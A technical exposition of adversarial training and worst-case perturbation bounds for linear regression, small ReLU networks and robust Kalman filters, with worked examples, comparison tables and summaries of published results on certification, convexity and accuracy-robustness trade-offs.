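Because γ is fixed, the size of the perturbation varies from example to example. For Θ = diag(2, 1), r = (1, 1) and γ = 8, the perturbation is (0.5, 0.143), which has length 0.52 and is also the exact worst perturbation for that length limit. Since δ is proportional to r, doubling the residual doubles the perturbation, and an example with zero residual is not perturbed.

With one output, the penalised adversary multiplies the residual r by γ/(γ − ‖w‖₂²), so every residual doubles when ‖w‖₂² is half of γ. An adversary with a fixed limit ε instead adds ε‖w‖₂ to the residual's absolute value.

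Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi applied the same idea to neural networks. If the loss is smooth enough and γ is large enough, the penalised problem is again concave in the perturbation, and gradient ascent can solve it.

Adding γε² to the penalised value gives the dual upper bound for a fixed limit ε. When the residual is zero, this bound is γε², while the exact maximum is s₁²ε².

### Bounds from below and from above

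Some approximations give a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and others give an upper bound. The loss caused by any allowed perturbation is a lower bound, so the first-order step, projected gradient ascent and rounding all give lower bounds. The tangent's prediction is also a lower bound in linear regression, because the loss is convex and a convex function never falls below its tangent. The eigenvalue bound, the penalty and the semidefinite relaxation give upper bounds.

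Showing that a model is vulnerable requires a lower bound on the maximum, while showing that it is safe requires an upper bound. The table compares the methods for Θ = diag(2, 1) and a Euclidean limit of 1.

| Method | Type of bound | r = (1, 1) | r = (0, 1) | r = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent's prediction | lower | 6.47 | 3 | 0 |
| First-order step, taken as zero if undefined | lower | 9.87 | 4 | 0 |
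| Gradient ascent from zero | lower | 10.20 | 4 | 0 |
| Better of a zero and a random start | lower | 10.20 | 5.33 | 4 |
| **Exact worst-case loss** | | 10.20 | 5.33 | 4 |
| Penalty with the best γ | upper | 10.20 | 5.33 | 4 |
| Eigenvalue bound | upper | 10.47 | 7 | 4 |
| Penalty with γ = 5 | upper | 11.25 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Triangle inequality | upper | 11.66 | 9 | 4 |

The lower bounds are least reliable where the gradient is zero or misses the most-stretched direction. The eigenvalue and triangle bounds can be loose when r = (0, 1), because they allow for a single perturbation that takes full advantage of both the existing residual and the largest singular value, even if no such perturbation exists. Both bounds are exact when the residual is zero, because the perturbation then only has to exploit the largest singular value.

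When a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case loss are equal, their shared value is the exact maximum. If they differ only slightly, they may still be accurate enough for practical use. For r = (1, 1), the first-order step and the eigenvalue bound place the worst-case loss between 9.87 and 10.47 with very little computation.

### A hidden layer of ReLU units

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) extends the one-output formula to a neural network with a hidden layer of N ReLU units. Each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, minus a constant that makes the average output zero. The rows of the first-layer weight matrix W are fixed random unit vectors, and training chooses only the weights θ that combine the hidden units' outputs into the prediction f(x).

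For a Euclidean limit, the largest error is approximately

|t − f(x)| + ε‖WᵀD(x)θ‖₂

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose input is positive and a 0 for each of the others. The vector WᵀD(x)θ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input. The network thus behaves like a linear model whose weights depend on the example.

A ReLU unit is linear except at zero, so the approximation fails only for units that the perturbation switches on or off. Suppose a network has just one unit, with weight 1 and input −0.1. The gradient is zero, but a perturbation of 1 raises the unit's output by 0.9. In a large random layer, few units are this close to switching. The squared changes to the units' inputs also sum to at most ε²‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. This sum stays bounded as the layer grows, so the typical change per unit becomes very small.

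The result assumes Gaussian inputs, a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, and output weights that are not concentrated on a few units. The error term is of order log(d)/d^(1/6), which decreases slowly. Ignoring the unknown constant, it is about 2.2 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and falls below 1 only at about 24 million inputs. Even so, with 100 inputs and 300 training examples, the errors of trained models closely matched the theory's predictions. But the formula is not a certified bound for any particular network.

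Hassani and Javanmard use an approximation to work out how the size of the layer affects robustness after adversarial training. A very large layer can predict best when there is no adversary, but adding units can increase the error when the adversary is strong. With three times as many examples as inputs and a perturbation limit of at least 1, the trained model had a larger worst-case error than a model that always predicts zero, whatever the size of the layer.

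### Certified regression

One way to get an upper bound for a general network is to change the model. Randomised smoothing replaces the prediction f(x) with g(x), the average of f over copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. This averaging limits how fast g can vary, even if f is too complicated to analyse.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use this to find a radius R within which no perturbation can change g by more than a tolerance τ. They consider all functions whose predictions have variance at most C under the noise, and find the one that could change most. This gives

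R = σ√(log(1 + τ²/C))

If the gradient G of the smoothed prediction is also known, the largest possible change at distance R falls to

R‖G‖₂ + √(C − σ²‖G‖₂²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

and bisection finds the largest R for which this is at most τ.

For a linear model, the second bound reproduces the exact formula. The second term measures how much of the variation under noise a linear function cannot explain. Here the variance is C = σ²‖w‖₂² and the gradient is w, so that term vanishes and the largest change is R‖w‖₂. The bound that uses only the variance is weaker. If ‖w‖₂, σ and τ are all 1, it certifies a radius of only 0.83, whereas the true radius is 1.

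Earlier methods by Rekavandi and co-authors, α-smoothing in 2024 and RS-Reg in 2025, estimate how often the noisy predictions fall within an acceptable range. According to Zhang and Frank, this discards information about how the prediction changes within that range. The approach also ties the guarantee to the original model's output, although users receive the smoothed prediction. In tests on predicting the rotation angle of MNIST digits, Zhang and Frank used the gradient to certify considerably larger radii than α-smoothing did.

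The certificate limits how much the smoothed model's prediction can change. To bound the model's error, one has to add the size of its residual to that limit, just as the one-output formula adds |r| to ε‖w‖₂. In practice, C and ‖G‖₂ have to be estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability.

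## What exact and approximate solutions do to training

The outer minimisation over the weights is convex for every norm and any number of outputs, even though the adversary's problem is non-convex. For a fixed perturbation δ, the residual Θ(x + δ) − t is linear in the weights apart from a constant, so its squared length is a convex function of the weights. The worst-case loss on an example is the maximum of these functions over all allowed δ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The training loss averages these worst-case losses over the examples, so it is convex too.

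The proof does not depend on the shape of the allowed set, so it covers clipped inputs, sparse perturbations and limits on a whole dataset. It also covers regression with several outputs under the maximum norm. In that case, every local minimum of the worst-case loss is still a global minimum, but computing that loss for the current weights is NP-hard.

Differentiating the loss with respect to the weights, with a worst perturbation held fixed, gives a subgradient of the worst-case loss, which can be used to improve the weights. The same perturbation is still allowed at any other weights, so the worst-case loss there is at least the loss from this perturbation, which never falls below its tangent at the current weights. If an approximate attack always comes within η of the maximum loss, the tangent still never exceeds the worst-case loss, but it may be up to η below it at the current weights.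 Subgradient descent with suitably decreasing steps can therefore still get within about η of the lowest possible worst-case loss.

### The first-order term and the claim of 2015

Lyu and colleagues also supported their claim of difficulty by arguing that the first-order approximation simplifies the maximisation but makes the minimisation over the weights non-convex. This happens, for example, in a model with a single weight θ when x = 1, t = 1 and ε = 1.2. The approximation is then (1 − θ)² + 2.4|θ||1 − θ|, and the exact worst-case loss is (|1 − θ| + 1.2|θ|)².

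| Weight θ | Unperturbed loss | First-order approximation | Exact worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 4.05 | 4.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 5.29 |

The approximation has a local minimum at θ = 0, rises to about 1.03 at θ = 1/7, and then falls to its global minimum at θ = 1. The exact loss is convex and has its only minimum at θ = 0. Minimising the approximation therefore gives θ = 1, where the worst-case loss is 44% higher than for a model that always predicts zero.

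The approximation can lose convexity because of the term it drops. For a fixed δ, the tangent's prediction is (θ − 1)(θ − 1 + 2θδ), where the coefficient of θ² is 1 + 2δ, which is negative when δ is below −1/2. If the limit on the size of δ is at most 1/2, the approximation is still convex. For limits between 1/2 and 1, it is non-convex but has a single minimum at θ = 1, which is also the exact solution. For limits above 1, the exact solution moves to θ = 0, but the approximation's global minimum stays at θ = 1 however large the limit is.

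The same happens in larger models, because the approximation treats every perfect fit as completely robust. If many sets of weights fit perfectly, the approximation does not push training toward small ones, although large ones are much more vulnerable.

The claim about non-convexity is correct for the squared loss, but the non-convexity comes from the approximation and is not evidence that the exact problem is hard. For the unsquared loss that Lyu and colleagues wrote down, the claim fails when there is one output, because the tangent to |r| gives the exact worst-case error, |r| + ε‖w‖*, wherever the residual is not zero.

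With several outputs, the approximation can make the unsquared loss non-convex too. One example has a single input x = 1, two outputs with targets (1, 0), and a perturbation limit of 1. The approximation gives about 0.71 for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), but 1 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0). A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints. The exact worst-case error is 1 at all three points.

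In practice, Lyu and colleagues train on the actual loss at the perturbed input, not the loss predicted by the tangent. In the one-weight example, this equals the worst-case loss except at θ = 1, where the step is zero and so is the computed loss.

### Approximations that keep training convex

An approximation of the worst-case loss stays convex in the weights if it is a maximum of convex functions. Replacing the limit on ‖δ‖ with a penalty meets this condition for a fixed multiplier γ, because the subtracted term γ‖δ‖² does not depend on the weights. The semidefinite relaxation also meets it, because the relaxed loss is a convex quadratic function of the weights for each allowed matrix X.

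Minimising the semidefinite relaxation gives a training guarantee even where the inner maximisation is NP-hard. Under the maximum norm, the relaxation is at least the worst-case loss and at most π/2 times that loss. The weights that minimise it therefore have a worst-case loss at most π/2 times the lowest possible. Solving a semidefinite program finds these weights in polynomial time, although the program becomes very large when there are many examples.

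Under a Euclidean limit, the triangle bound (‖r‖ + εs₁)² is also convex in the weights. It is at most twice the worst-case loss, because the adversary can always reach at least ‖r‖² + ε²s₁² by moving in one of the two opposite most-stretched directions. Weights that minimize this bound therefore have a worst-case loss at most twice the lowest possible. The bound is simpler to train on than the exact maximum, but it does not account for whether the residual and the most-stretched direction are aligned.

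### When the model fits perfectly, and when it gives up

With one output and a separate limit for each example, we can use the exact formula to describe the trained weights when the limits are small and when they are large. The one-weight model changes from a perfect fit to a zero weight at ε = 1. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) show that larger models generally have two such thresholds.

Let X be the data matrix and t the vector of n targets. The weights are all zero at the optimum if and only if

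ε ≥ ‖Xᵀt‖/‖t‖₁

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the adversary. At this limit, no small change of the weights reduces the residuals enough to make up for the vulnerability it adds.

The other threshold applies if the rows of X are linearly independent, so that some weights fit every target exactly. Let α be the vector that maximises αᵀt subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. Among the weights that fit perfectly, those with the smallest dual norm are optimal for training if and only if

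ε ≤ 1/(n maxᵢ|αᵢ|)

A perfect fit can be optimal for a whole range of limits because of the cross term in the worst-case loss:

(|r| + ε‖w‖*)² = r² + 2ε‖w‖*|r| + ε²‖w‖*²

The cross term has a kink at r = 0, so moving a residual slightly away from zero increases the loss in proportion to |r|, whereas r² alone would hardly change. This kink makes residuals exactly zero, just as a similar kink in the Lasso penalty makes weights exactly zero.

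For two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), targets 3 and 4, and a Euclidean limit, α = (0.6, 0.8). The thresholds are therefore 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 and 5/7 ≈ 0.714.

| Limit ε | Trained weights |
|---|---|
| up to 0.625 | (3, 4) |
| 0.65 | (3, 3.84) |
| 0.70 | (3, 3.53) |
| 0.71 | (1.82, 2.19) |
| 0.714 and above | (0, 0) |

As the limit rises, the model first stops fitting the second example, while it still fits the first exactly. Both weights then fall to zero over a narrow range of limits. Ridge regression would instead shrink both weights by the same factor, without ever fitting either example exactly or reaching zero.

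Ribeiro and colleagues observed this abrupt change in simulations with 60 examples and 200 features. The training error of the adversarially trained models dropped to zero at the predicted limit, while the error of ridge regression and the Lasso only approached zero as the penalty vanished.

With the number of examples fixed at 60, the lower threshold rose with the number of features, so the same perfectly fitting weights were optimal against stronger adversaries. But this robustness depends on using the right norm. If the weights have the smallest Euclidean norm but the adversary's limit is in the maximum norm, the bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues cite examples in which adding features makes such models more vulnerable.

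### Why the trained weights have no general formula

Between the thresholds, the formula for the inner maximum does not give a formula for the weights. Consider a Euclidean limit and suppose that no residual is zero. Setting the gradient of the total worst-case loss to zero gives

(XᵀX + κI)w = Xᵀt − ε‖w‖₂Xᵀs, with κ = ε‖r‖₁/‖w‖₂ + nε²

where s contains the signs of the residuals. If we knew κ, s and ‖w‖₂, this would be a linear system like the one for ridge regression. But all three depend on the weights we are trying to find. If some residuals are zero, we also have to find out which ones.

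A computer can still find the weights to any desired precision. Training is a convex quadratic program under the maximum norm or the 1-norm, and a second-order cone program under the Euclidean norm.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* shows that more can be said about training when the data are random. It assumes independent standard normal features, Gaussian noise and a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. With unlimited data, the most robust weights are the true weights divided by 1 + γ, where γ solves a pair of equations. With limited data, as the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio, the length of the trained weights and their distance from the true weights approach values that depend on the solution of a min-max problem in five scalar variables. The result predicts the model's errors accurately but does not give the individual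 weights.

### Likeness to the Lasso and ridge regression

The worst-case loss resembles the ridge regression objective when perturbations are limited in Euclidean norm, and the Lasso objective when they are limited in maximum norm. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods by plotting how the weights changed with the perturbation limit or the penalty. They used the Diabetes data, which contain ten measurements and a disease progression score for each of 442 patients. Training against maximum-norm perturbations set many weights to zero, and its curves were almost indistinguishable from the Lasso's. The Euclidean version resembled ridge regression, except that its weights became exactly zero at large limits.

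For part of these curves, the likeness has an exact explanation. Suppose that all targets are positive, each feature has mean zero, and the weights are small enough for every prediction to stay below its target. The average absolute residual is then the average target t̄, whatever the weights. Expanding the square gives

average worst-case loss = average r² + 2εt̄‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

The last two terms depend only on the dual norm and increase with it. For a maximum-norm limit, the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, so the same weights solve the Lasso for some penalty strength. For a Euclidean limit, they solve ridge regression. The matching penalty strength depends on the data, and no formula converts between it and the perturbation limit.

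Ribeiro and colleagues show that a similar relation holds approximately for targets of either sign if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. One clear difference between the methods is the abrupt change to a perfect fit, which occurs when there are more features than examples.

### Choosing the limit without knowing the noise

The penalty of the Lasso has to match the size of the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. For adversarial training under the maximum norm, the 2023 paper proves an error bound that holds when ε is greater than

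3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁

where e is the noise vector. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required limit does not change. The square-root Lasso, which minimises the length of the residual vector plus a multiple of ‖w‖₁, has the same advantage.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the features never exceed M in absolute value, a suitable limit is of order M√((log d)/n). For true weights of fixed 1-norm, the trained model's average squared distance from the true predictions on the training inputs is then at most of order Mσ√((log d)/n). With enough examples, the limit is above the threshold for a perfect fit, so the result does not apply to weights that also fit the noise.

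Xie and Huo proved a faster rate in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024). As Ribeiro and colleagues summarise it, the error bound is proportional to s(log d)/n if only s of the true weights are non-zero and the features satisfy a condition that rules out near-dependence within small groups. Quadrupling the number of examples cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves the earlier one. The Lasso has the same rate under these conditions, but it requires the noise level to be known.

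The theory also suggests a default limit. Without the factor 3, the expression above is the threshold for zero weights when noise replaces the targets. Ribeiro and colleagues simulate this threshold for random noise and use its 95th percentile as the default. If the targets are unrelated to the features, the trained weights are then zero about 95% of the time. They leave out the factor 3 because the smaller limit works better in their experiments.

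In a test of predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, the model trained with the default limit explained 35% of the variance in the test data, compared with 38% for a Lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation. The uncertainty ranges of the two results overlapped widely, so the default limit made tuning unnecessary without a clear loss of accuracy.

### Faster training algorithms

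General convex solvers are slow when there are many features. For regression, Ribeiro and colleagues solve a series of weighted ridge regressions instead. Their method uses the fact that the square of a sum of non-negative numbers aⱼ equals the smallest value of Σaⱼ²/ηⱼ over positive shares ηⱼ that add up to one. The minimum occurs when the shares are proportional to the aⱼ.

Under the maximum norm, the worst-case error of example i is Sᵢ = |rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁. Applying the identity to Sᵢ² separates the residual from the weights. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

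1. With the shares fixed, minimise Σᵢ(Sᵢ/|rᵢ|)rᵢ² + Σⱼγⱼwⱼ² over the weights, keeping the coefficients constant. This is a weighted ridge regression.
2. Recompute every Sᵢ and set γⱼ = ε(ΣᵢSᵢ)/|wⱼ|.

The printed update leaves out the factor ε in Sᵢ. A weight close to zero receives a large penalty in the next round, and a residual close to zero receives a large coefficient. The method therefore pushes some weights and some residuals towards exactly zero, as the theory predicts. A tiny constant prevents division by zero.

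With more features than examples, each ridge regression requires on the order of n²d + n³ operations. If both numbers are large, the conjugate gradient method finds an approximate solution faster. An approximate solution is enough because the coefficients are about to change anyway. On the full wheat data, the new solver converged in less than five minutes, while the general solver CVXPY had not converged after a day.

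For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues use a different method. The dual norm has kinks, which slow down gradient descent, so they replace ε‖w‖* with an additional variable constrained to be at least as large. This makes the loss smooth. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects back onto the allowed set. After k steps, the guaranteed error is of order 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum, compared with 1/√k for gradient descent on examples perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. Both approaches use the exact inner maximum, so the difference comes entirely from the outer minimisation.

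These solvers rely on the one-output formula. Ribeiro and colleagues note that classifiers with several outputs would require extending it. They also suggest kernel regression, a non-linear method, as a possible extension, because kernel methods can solve the ridge regressions in each round.

### Accuracy and robustness

Training against perturbations usually also changes the error on unperturbed inputs. The formula from *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* gives the errors on perturbed and unperturbed inputs for the true weights multiplied by a constant. The table uses that paper's example, with unlimited data and test-time perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. The errors are squared and scaled so that the noise alone contributes 1.

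| Fraction of the true weights | Error on unperturbed inputs | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true weights are the most accurate without an adversary, but under attack they do slightly worse than predicting zero every time. Shrinking them by about half gives the lowest worst-case error but raises the ordinary error by 23%. Shrinking them only to 0.75 gives most of the gain in robustness with a much smaller loss of accuracy. No linear model can avoid this trade-off here, because more data would not change the true weights.

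With limited data, adversarial training can reduce the error on both perturbed and unperturbed inputs. When there are fewer examples than features, training with small and moderate perturbation limits reduces the error on unperturbed inputs, because it shrinks the weights and so the model fits less of the noise. With ten times as many examples as features, the model fits little noise anyway, and the error on unperturbed inputs soon rises with the limit. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the predicted errors. As the number of examples per feature grows, adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off between the two errors.

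Maurya and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced test error on real data. They predicted the number of comments on blog posts, with 5,000 posts for training and 5,000 for testing, and used the exact worst perturbation in every step of gradient descent. The mean squared error on the test posts was 11.66 both without perturbations and with random ones. Worst-case perturbations lowered it to 11.18 under the Euclidean norm and 11.20 under the maximum norm, a reduction of about 4% on one split of one dataset. This suggests that the direction of the perturbations mattered, but not that adversarial training generally improves accuracy.

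In the solver paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested regression models on perturbed data, letting each feature change by up to 0.2 in seven datasets. They compared adversarial training at the default limit with a tuned Lasso, using the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always predicting the mean. Adversarial training scored higher on all seven datasets. Its advantage was smallest on diamond prices (0.64 against 0.61) and largest on the ages of abalone (0.18 against −0.37). Some advantage was to be expected, because the Lasso's penalty had been tuned for unperturbed inputs.

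### Training with several outputs

Zhang and colleagues show in Kalman filtering experiments that exact training is also practical with several outputs and a Euclidean limit on the perturbation. In each training step, they draw random trajectories of the system, compute the exact worst perturbation of the measurements with Algorithm 1, and update the weights with a gradient step that reduces the resulting loss. Because the expected worst-case loss is convex in the weights, this stochastic gradient descent converges to the best linear estimator if the step size decreases suitably.

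How much accuracy must be given up for robustness depends on observability, or how strongly the state affects the measurements. If different states produce almost the same measurements, the estimator needs large weights to distinguish them, and these weights also amplify perturbations. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between worst-case and ordinary squared error is at least proportional to the limit on perturbation size, the standard deviation of the measurement noise and the sum of the squared weights.

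Simulations with a limit of 0.5 confirmed this pattern. As a two-dimensional system became harder to observe, both errors rose and the trade-off became more severe. In another experiment, when observability was low, the robust estimator had a much lower worst-case error than the standard Kalman smoother, which estimates a past state from earlier and later measurements. This advantage shrank as observability improved.

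Zhang and colleagues also trained a small neural network, using 100 steps of projected gradient ascent to search for each perturbation because their exact algorithm covers only linear models. The network showed the same trade-off as the linear estimator, with roughly the same combinations of errors. Because gradient ascent can miss the worst perturbation, the network's true worst-case errors may have been higher than those measured.

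The last simulation replaced the adversary with sensor drift, a slow oscillation added to the measurements. Zhang and colleagues compared a robust filter trained at a limit of 0.75 against three standard designs: the Kalman filter, the H∞ filter, which guards against worst-case disturbances, and a mixture of the two. The Kalman filter was the most accurate with random noise alone. With drift, the robust filter did much better than the Kalman and H∞ filters and slightly better than the mixture, even though the researchers had tuned the mixture for this situation. The filter trained on exact worst-case perturbations also handled a non-adversarial disturbance well, but the evidence comes from a single simulated system.
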